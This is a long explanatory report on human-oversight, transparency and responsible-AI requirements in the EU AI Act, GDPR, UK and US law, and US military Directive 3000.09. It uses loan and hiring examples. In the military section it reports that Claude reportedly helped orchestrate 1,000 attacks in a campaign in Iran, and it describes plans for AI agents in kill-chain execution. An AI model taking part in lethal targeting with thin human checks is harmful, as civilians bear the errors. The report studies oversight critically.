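# Human oversight, transparency and responsible-AI practice in security and other high-stakes sectors: what is required and whether it prevents harm

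## The three demands and the terms they use

Laws, military directives and professional guidelines now set conditions on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that can seriously harm someone, such as whom to strike, whom to stop at a border, how to treat a tumour, and who gets a loan or a disability benefit. Most of these conditions fall under three headings: responsible-AI practice, transparency and human oversight. The three require different things of different people, and an organisation can do well on one and badly on another, but official documents often treat them as one.

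A loan decision illustrates the difference. A bank buys software that scores applications. The software rates one applicant as likely to default and recommends refusal, and an employee has to confirm the refusal before the bank sends the letter.

Responsible-AI practice is the routine work of assessing the software's risks, testing it on past applications, documenting it, training the staff, monitoring its performance and reporting incidents. Before the system is used, this work may include a written analysis, called an impact assessment, of whom the system could harm and how the bank will prevent that harm. None of this requires anyone to open this applicant's file. Two organisations share the work. In EU terms, the provider is the company that developed the software and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the bank that uses it.

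Transparency concerns what each party can learn about the software and its decisions. The applicant may want to know that software scored her, and why it scored her low. The employee needs to know where the software tends to go wrong, and a regulator will want the test records. Transparency does not ensure human oversight, because a bank could clearly explain a refusal to the applicant even if no person had considered her case.

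Human oversight means that people monitor the system in use, judge its output, and can correct, override or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, deciding and intervening, where deciding includes choosing to do nothing. In the bank, the overseers are the employee who confirms refusals and perhaps a manager who watches the refusal rate.

One demand can partly substitute for another. In 2019 the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel set up by the European Commission, treated human oversight as one safeguard among several. In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) interpret this to mean that intensive testing could make up for limited human supervision. Whether that substitution is worthwhile depends on how much the human supervision was achieving.

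### In, on and out of the loop

The bank has a human in the loop, meaning the software's output takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the software would send refusals by itself while a person watched and could step in. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) separates both from setups where the human is out of the loop and the AI runs without direct human input or intervention.

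Writers use the terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. The expert group, quoted in *Human Agency and Oversight*, described human in the loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, which it said "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". The group also counted intervention during a system's design as "on the loop", which many later writers would not. Its third label, "human in command", means that people keep ultimate authority over the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds its own category, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review performance in aggregate.

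Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), argue that being in the loop and being on the loop are different kinds of role. Without the employee in the bank's current process, no refusal would be issued, because his approval is part of what makes the decision, whereas refusals would continue without a person on the loop. Baum and Laux conclude that oversight proper is the latter, corrective role, which stands outside the process. One person can hold both roles, but then he is checking a decision that is partly his own. They suggest adding a second, structurally independent overseer at a higher level, who looks at patterns across many decisions or at compliance with the rules.

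Policy documents mostly ignore this distinction. According to Griesel and Matschak, the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI listed prior validation by a human as an example of oversight. Common usage follows the Commission, so the confirming employee counts as an overseer, though this label doesn't resolve the worry about independence.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the oversight arrangement to the risk, with a person in the loop where the stakes are medium or high and on the loop where they are low. Bank loan approval is one of its test cases. This approach assumes that a person closer to each decision gives more protection, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives some reason to doubt. Approving each decision is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and it degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Monitoring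 relies on sustained attention, which fades. Aggregate review can handle high volume but detects harm to individuals late. The book recommends layering the arrangements by stakes, for example by requiring individual approval only above a certain sum or for vulnerable people.

The bank's software is a decision-support system, which recommends or scores while a person formally decides. An override is the reviewer's decision to depart from the software's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the employee confirms the refusal although the payslips in front of him contradict the income figure the software used. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement.

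Because both errors exist, the number of overrides alone is weak evidence of how well an employee oversees the model. An employee who never overrides it may not be checking its decisions, or the model may be very good. One who overrides it every day may be approving creditworthy applicants it wrongly rejected, or loans that will default.

### Before, during and after the decision

People can also oversee a system at different times. Before use, the bank might set the software to pass any file with conflicting income records to a person instead of scoring it. During use, the employee confirms or overrides its score. Afterwards, someone might review a sample of last month's refusals or reopen a case because the applicant complained. The Commission's White Paper gave examples of each: built-in limits on the system, approval before an output takes effect, live monitoring with the power to switch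 the system off, and later human review that can reverse a decision.

Researchers have their own names for these stages. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses the terms anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous oversight. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg calls them design time, run time and inspection time. She also points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only part of this range. It requires oversight while a high-risk AI system is in use. The Act applies the label "high-risk" to the uses it regulates most strictly without banning them.

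In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The EDPS treats oversight while a system is in use as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still stop an output before it harms anyone. Checking a sample of decisions afterwards is cheaper, but by then applicants, for example, have already received any refusal letters, and those outside the sample get no check.

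Later review can examine many decisions together, an advantage that the EDPS's ranking somewhat obscures. A reviewer cannot tell from the rejection of one woman whether the software rejects women too often. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, a working group on software that matches job applicants to vacancies separated risks to individuals from aggregate risks such as long-term discrimination. Even a careful reviewer who sees one file at a time is poorly placed to notice aggregate risks.

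### "Meaningful" and "effective"

Rules often use "meaningful" and "effective" interchangeably when they ask for oversight. The EDPS defines them separately, but notes that its definitions are not a legal interpretation. Oversight is meaningful when a person is actively involved, has the power and position to monitor the system substantively, and improves the quality of its decisions, rather than performing a formality. It is effective when the person's involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, or making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable.

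The first definition is mainly about the reviewer's part in the decision and the second is mainly about results, although they overlap because "improves the quality" is already a claim about results. The distinction is useful because a reviewer can meet the first definition without meeting the second. If the bank gives its employee twenty minutes per file, full access to the data and real authority, his involvement is substantive as far as an observer can tell. But if his overrides are wrong as often as they are right, it isn't effective, and the bank can discover this only by comparing outcomes.

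Having a person present is not enough to meet either standard. By the time the employee opens the file, the software has selected the relevant data, drawn inferences from them and framed the case as a refusal. If he accepts the recommendation because a computer produced it, the decision is effectively automated. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term from the researcher Ben Wagner, and proposes that deployers treat a system as if it were acting alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

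The employee may also lack the freedom to disagree. If he overrides a rejection and the applicant later defaults, he will be held responsible for the loss, whereas probably nobody will question him for confirming it. In a public-sector example from the EDPS, Poland's employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. This arrangement would still have met a rule that required only a human in the loop.

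### From control rooms to principles to law

Engineers faced these problems long before the current wave of AI. In the 1950s Paul Fitts, a founder of human-factors engineering (the study of how people work with machines), listed what people do better and what machines do better so that designers could divide tasks accordingly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an organisation automates a task because the machine outperforms the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is working properly. The operator cannot follow the machine's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She wrote, in a passage that the EDPS quotes, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

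In the bank's case, her argument is strongest if the employee sees only what the software saw, and weaker if he can telephone the applicant. Langer and colleagues report on a seminar whose participants described parts of today's oversight debate as "old human factors wine in a new bottle".

Some of the confusion over the phrase "human in the loop" comes from its mixed origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply feedback for a model to learn from. A person who marks an email as spam is in the loop in the machine-learning sense but exercises little oversight.

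The weapons debate also produced two rival standards. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", under which a person understands, limits and is accountable for each use of force. The US military's standard for weapons with autonomous functions is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve every strike.

General principles for AI followed in 2019 and 2020. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which its expert group presented on 8 April, lists seven requirements, with human agency and oversight, transparency, and accountability as separate items. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its current wording names human agency and oversight as a safeguard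 and calls for information that lets people harmed by an output challenge it. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five principles for combat and non-combat uses of AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. According to its *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), "responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care, and "governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Neither principle requires a human in the loop for each decision.

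None of these texts gave a refused loan applicant an enforceable right. A binding rule already existed in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018 and gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Article 14 of the Act made the expert group's language about oversight a legal duty. The demand for human oversight has since spread to the most advanced systems. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

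### What the human is there for

Whether oversight works depends on what it is supposed to do. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness as achieving the objective, which they take to be mainly reducing risk, though they acknowledge others, including accuracy, human autonomy, accountability and liability. Four purposes recur in the rules, and evidence that oversight serves one often doesn't show that it serves another.

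The most obvious purpose of human oversight is to reduce errors. Testing whether it does requires comparing the software alone with the software plus a reviewer, against some record of the right answers. This is difficult in lending because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank can tell from its records that some overrides turned out well or badly, but not how many refusals the employee should have overridden and didn't.

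Reducing discrimination is a separate aim from reducing errors, because a reviewer can cut the total number of errors and still leave one group with a larger share of those that remain. For example, an employee might mainly correct errors that affect applicants whose circumstances resemble his own. Researchers therefore need results for each group, with and without the reviewer.

Human oversight is also meant to make someone answerable for the decision. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the human in the loop two jobs: to spot and correct misbehaviour, and to bear the consequences of mistakes, which gives that person a reason to avoid them. Checking the second job requires evidence about who had authority, what that person knew and what happened after a mistake, which accuracy figures don't provide. The fact that somebody was blamed is weak evidence that the second job is being done, because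 the person nearest the machine may have had no real power over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because blaming them protects the technological system much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

The final purpose is respect for the person affected. A loan applicant may reasonably want a person to hear her explanation before the bank turns her down, even if the decision stays the same. Appeal files and interviews with applicants are more relevant evidence here than default rates, which don't bear on this purpose. Respect can conflict with accuracy if a reviewer who listens is sometimes misled by a convincing explanation.

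The EDPS follows Sterz and colleagues in treating risk reduction as the main purpose of oversight, and Article 14 likewise aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. On that view, a reviewer who reassures applicants but catches no errors has failed. Someone who values oversight mainly for answerability or respect could disagree, and an experiment in which reviewers did not improve accuracy would leave much of their argument unaffected.

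## What general law requires of high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to meet seven requirements, including human oversight, before a company may sell it. The other six cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for the buyer, and accuracy and security. They affect oversight because they largely determine the quality of the system and information the overseer works with.

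Suppose a software company sells a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and a logistics firm uses it to choose 30 of 2,000 applicants to interview. A recruiter at the firm sees the ranking, can open any application, and draws up the interview list. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the logistics firm is the deployer. Neither has to comply with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

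### Whether the system is high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs outside assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III of the Act, which lists areas such as education, credit, policing and employment. The ranking program falls under employment.

Under Article 6(3), even a system with a listed use isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The exception covers narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work for a human assessment, among other things. The vendor makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system, and no authority reviews the judgement beforehand. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this leaves a gap, because a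 tool meant only to support a decision may still sway the person who makes it, and it is unclear how anyone would prove that it didn't. Once the vendor has classified its system as not high-risk, the oversight requirement, including its provision on automation bias, no longer applies.

The ranking program can't use this exception. Systems that profile people are excluded, and scoring candidates from their personal data is profiling. A program that only sorted applications by vacancy could probably use it.

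Software that only advises a recruiter can still be high-risk, according to draft guidelines that the Commission published in 2026, after missing its legal deadline of 2 February. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the draft, human involvement doesn't affect classification because it can't change the purpose for which a company intends a system. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so a vendor can't cite that oversight as a reason for escaping the category. The vendor can't escape by splitting up the product either. If one program extracts skills from CVs and another scores them, the draft treats them as a single system when their joint output materially influences who gets an interview.

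### What the vendor must do before the sale

The vendor must start with risk management. Article 9 requires it to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. For example, a program that learned from past hires who were mostly men may mark women down. The vendor must reduce such a risk through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for what it can't eliminate, and tell the buyer about the rest. It must also test the program against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The remaining risk has to be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act sets no acceptable level, and the vendor first decides whether the risk qualifies. Article 9 also covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or technical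 information, which arguably excludes the risk created when an employer gives its recruiter far too many files.

Under Article 10, the data used to train and test the program must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The vendor must check the data for bias. It may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this check only if no other data would work.

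Article 11 requires a technical file showing how the system meets the requirements. The vendor must complete it before the sale and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. Candidates have no right under this article to see it.

Article 12 of the Act requires less specific logging for hiring systems than for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Logs for the biometric systems must have certain minimum contents, including who verified each match. A hiring system must only be able to record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation. Read literally, the rule would let a vendor comply without logging whether the recruiter opened an application or how long she spent on it, although those records would be among the best evidence of whether she was overseeing the system.

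Article 13, headed "transparency", covers information for the employer. The instructions for use must give the program's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, the measures for human oversight and, "when appropriate", the program's performance for particular groups. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without setting a figure, and protection against tampering. In a hiring program, tampering could include applicants hiding instructions to the software in the white space of a CV.

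For most Annex III systems, including this one, the vendor assesses its own compliance, then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. According to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law of July 2026, the rules on outside assessment bodies currently concern only the biometric systems in Annex III.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14(1) requires the vendor to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to reduce risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The vendor can build these measures into the software, specify them for the employer to carry out, or do both.

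None of this requires a person to approve each output. The Act requires individual confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must verify a match, with exceptions for police and border authorities. A hiring system with a human on the loop could satisfy Article 14 if that level of oversight were proportionate to the system's risks.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

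- **Understand and monitor (a).** The recruiter must be able to grasp the program's capacities and limitations and to detect anomalies. She would need to know, for example, that the vendor tested it mainly on CVs from one country. If the share of women among the top-ranked candidates suddenly halves, she will notice only if the software shows her totals.
- **Remain aware of automation bias (b).** The clause applies "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which describes the ranking program exactly.
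- **Interpret the output (c).** A score of 72 might be a prediction of job performance, or it might measure resemblance to people the firm hired before. A recruiter who confuses the two will misuse it even if she is paying full attention.
- **Disregard, override or reverse (d).** She must be able to do this "in any particular situation", and also to decide not to use the program at all. Software that sent interview invitations to the top 30 with no way to change the list would fail.
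- **Intervene or stop (e).** The system needs a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This wording suits a machine tool. If the recruiter halts a ranking halfway through 2,000 applications, a safe state presumably means that nobody is rejected on the strength of half a ranking, but the clause gives no guidance.

A recruiter could have all of these abilities and still forward the top 30 names each week without reading them. Whether the vendor would then be in breach depends on how much weight a court gives to the word "effectively" in the first paragraph.

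### Automation bias and the split between vendor and employer

Laux and Ruschemeier believe clause (b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only bias the Act names, and it does not mention algorithm aversion. They read this as a choice to protect human autonomy, on the view that wrongly rejecting the machine's advice does less damage than wrongly following it. That view is easy to defend for a system that proposes arrests, but harder to defend in hiring, where either mistake denies some candidate an interview.

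Their main objection is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of two. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability, the social environment and interface design. The vendor controls the interface and the instructions, while the employer controls most of the rest. Yet Article 14 addresses only the vendor, and the employer's duties in Article 26 don't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together. Article 26 requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and they reason that if the legislature thought automation bias important enough to name, the necessary training must cover it. They call this interpretation plausible, and nothing in the text contradicts it, but no court has had the chance to adopt it.

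The Act does give vendors one way to influence how employers oversee the system. Article 14 lets the vendor specify oversight measures for the employer to implement. The vendor must describe these measures in the instructions for use, which the employer must follow. A vendor could therefore set a limit of, say, 40 candidates per recruiter per day. It has little commercial reason to do so, since the limit would make its product more expensive to use than a competitor's.

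Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, a vendor must check whether its measures work, and that if automation bias occurs, it can be evidence that they didn't. They expect many vendors to do the minimum and misread clause (b) as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy.

Proving it in a particular case would be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and one wrong decision rarely shows that a bias caused it. Re-running the recruiter's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only workable method for now. A psychologist might look at what the recruiter was told about automation bias, or at time stamps that suggest she wasn't paying attention. Such testimony would rely heavily on logs, which need not contain much for hiring systems.

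It can also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in which a vendor promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which falls short of the vendor's promise, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A recruiter who accepts the list may have deferred to the program, or she may have reasonably judged that the difference means little in so small a group. The vendor's 80% threshold doesn't bind her. She has to consider EU discrimination law, in which judges have relied more on context and less on statistics.

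### What the employer owes, and to whom

Article 26 gives the employer a shorter list of duties than the vendor has. The logistics firm must use the program according to the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with authority and support, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. A firm that recruits once a year might therefore delete one round's logs before the next begins, which would make a gradual increase in bias against some group hard to detect.

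The firm must also monitor the program. If it has reason to think that using the program as instructed may create a risk, as the Act defines it, to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the program and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that unlawfully disadvantages women could qualify, though the firm could report it only if someone noticed the problem.

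Candidates have a right to know that a high-risk system is being used on them, but only some employers must assess its effects on their rights beforehand. Article 27 requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. The assessment describes how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the authorities. A city council that bought the ranking program would have to do all this, but the logistics firm does not because it is an ordinary private employer. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum that national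 authorities can exceed, whereas the vendor's duties are fully harmonised across the EU.

Article 86 gives a rejected candidate a right to an explanation if the firm based its decision on the program's output and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the program's role and the main elements of the decision. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively. The article doesn't entitle her to a new decision or a human review. The firm can also explain only what it knows, which won't be much if its vendor supplied only an accuracy figure and a score.

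### When the duties start

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as the ranking program, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

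The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the deadline. A system counts as already on the market if the vendor first sold that type and model before the deadline, so if one customer buys the ranking program in November 2027, the vendor can keep selling the same version to new customers indefinitely. Public authorities and their suppliers, however, must bring even unchanged systems into compliance by 2 August 2030.

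On paper, candidates have had the right to an explanation since August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement is limited to Chapter III of the Act, and this right is in Article 86, in Chapter IX. It is doubtful how much candidates can do with it, because it applies to "high-risk" systems and the article that makes a hiring system high-risk is itself postponed. Read literally, the exemption for older systems also covers Article 86, since it applies to everything in the Act except the prohibitions.

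The logistics firm already has a training duty, but the same amendment weakened it. Until July 2026, companies that used AI had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### The missing standard

Harmonised standards were meant to define what words such as "effectively" and "appropriate" require in practice. European standards bodies write these technical documents, and a vendor that follows them is legally presumed to comply. One standard being drafted, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. White & Case reported after the amendment took effect that many of the technical standards for high-risk systems were still in development. Meanwhile, some national authorities have issued their own advice, including the Spanish AI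 supervisory agency, whose *Human oversight guideline* is devoted to Article 14.

The standard could require very different kinds of test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to resource-intensive empirical evaluations of whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the ranking program has an override button and that the manual mentions automation bias. In an empirical evaluation, an evaluator would give recruiters some rankings with known faults and count how many they caught. Only this kind of test would show a regulator whether oversight changes outcomes. Laux and Ruschemeier think empirical testing could be the gold standard, but expect little appetite for imposing it on every high-risk system. As a fallback, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified,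 with a reference to the current state of research so that vendors must keep it up to date.

### When a score is itself the decision

Adding a recruiter to the process doesn't change the system's classification under the AI Act, but it can remove a prohibition under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 allows solely automated decisions with significant effects only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or explicitly agreed to by the person affected. Unless the decision is authorised by law, that person can also demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. None of this applies if a person makes the decision, so companies have a reason to involve someone whether or not that person achieves anything.

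The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked the agency how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information, partly on the ground that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender relies on it heavily. Otherwise she couldn't have got an explanation from either of them, since the agency would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

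Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment broadly, as covering any case where the automated step was decisive for the outcome, even if the person at the end had real power to decide differently. On this reading, an employer could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, with a trained recruiter who understands automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. For the 1,970 candidates whom the logistics firm doesn't interview, whether the decision was automated would depend on how often the recruiter looked below the top of the list. However, the court was considering a score that one company passed to another, and it is less certain how far its reasoning extends to software that an employer runs itself. The GDPR also doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough, and an outsider can hardly ever prove that a person really decided.

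### The British and American versions

The UK inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The new wording makes clear that a token reviewer doesn't count. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't qualify.

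The same Act makes it less important to pass the test, because Britain no longer prohibits most significant automated decisions. An employer may let software reject candidates by itself if the employer tells them, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and offers human intervention on request. So a candidate may get no human review until she has been rejected and asks for one. Strict limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but aren't bound by it.

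The nearest US equivalent, memorandum M-25-21, binds only federal agencies. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued it in April 2025. The memo defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. As in the Commission's draft guidelines, human oversight doesn't take a system out of the category. The memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs.

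An agency with such a system must test it before use, write an impact assessment, monitor it, train its operators, offer people a way to appeal, and ensure human oversight suited to the use. The memo gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to adopt these practices or stop using the system, which is an earlier deadline than the European one. But its requirements are easier to avoid than the European ones, because an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after a written risk assessment. The memo also doesn't apply to private employers, including the logistics firm.

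### Military and national-security use

All four regimes leave out much of the security sector. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers police use of a surveillance system that the police share with an intelligence service. The GDPR doesn't cover activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, and a separate directive governs how police process personal data. British law lets an organisation set aside the rules on automated decisions where national security or defence requires it, and has a separate regime for the intelligence services. M-25-21 applies to the US Department of Defense, but not to AI in national security systems, a category that covers intelligence work, weapons and the command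 of forces.

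## Rules for armed forces and intelligence agencies

Most general AI laws exempt military and intelligence work, so the limits on AI in that work come from other sources. One is international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern conduct in war. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties apply to every weapon, but none is specific to AI. Most AI-specific rules are policies that defence ministries write for themselves and can rewrite or waive.

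### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The department updated it in January 2023 but left its core unchanged (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War.

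The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the original definition, which counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after someone activates it. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search 20 kilometres of coast for an hour and destroy any air-defence radar of a certain model, without knowing whether or where it will find one. The drone is autonomous because it chooses its own targets. A missile she fires at a radar she has already located is only semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself.

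The directive is best known for requiring that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and US officials have defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. Commanders can also exercise this judgment before launch. In the drone example, the commander decides that only the enemy's army uses this type of radar, that few civilians live on that stretch of coast, and that neither fact will change within an hour. If she has good grounds for these conclusions, the drone can meet the standard even if nobody approves the individual strike.

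The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve them twice, before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary responsible for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary responsible for acquisition joins them for the second. Supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack are exempt from this review, because a person often couldn't approve each interception in time. The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were defensive weapons of this kind.

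The Deputy Secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI law, records an enacted provision on notifying Congress of these waivers.

The testing rules are more concrete than the rule on judgment. Developers must verify the hardware and software, and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. For the drone, that would mean decoy radars and jamming. The weapon must finish its attacks within the area and time the commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions. A trained operator must be able to understand its controls. The directive thus lets testing replace some human supervision of the drone's individual choices.

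The senior review does not cover a large category of military AI, software that recommends targets to people. Because a person formally selects the target, the weapon then used is at most semi-autonomous. Yet this is the most visible way armed forces have used AI, from Israel's Lavender system in Gaza to the American campaign in Iran. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that campaign, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The mistaken US strike on a girls' school in Minab, early in the same war, drew scrutiny to this use of AI.

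### "Always in the loop"

In a 2026 statement to NOTUS, a Defense Department official described the policy differently, saying that humans are always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The official also said Directive 3000.09 maintains that an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous functions.

The directive does not require a person to be "in the loop" if that means approving each output before it takes effect. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can act without a person approving each output, and its approval process exists so that the military can field such weapons. The statement is easier to defend if launching the drone counts as the critical decision. It may also accurately describe current practice, since a military can have people approve every strike without a rule requiring it. But commanders could then drop the practice without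 breaking the directive.

The official added that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. This fits the directive well, but it concerns accountability, and a commander can be accountable for an attack that she had no opportunity to stop.

The directive is under revision. In early June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an updated version and rescinded the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, according to New Kerala's *Trump Signs Major AI Directive for US Military, Intelligence Security Framework* (2026). That policy, from October 2024, came with a framework that barred agencies from certain uses of AI, such as taking the human out of the loop in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

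The new memorandum covers intelligence agencies as well as the military. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls civil liberties and constitutional protections "non-negotiable" and makes commanders, directors and agency heads accountable for them, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly intelligence analysts should check an AI-generated lead before anyone acts on it.

People who know the directive disagree about how much the revision matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who led the previous update and has run an experiment on automation bias with Lauren Kahn, was less worried. He trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but thinks Congress should write the human role into law. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan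 (2026) proposes keeping the basic definitions but updating them.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January, five months before that memorandum, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders and commanders a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). It launches seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Units are to receive the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

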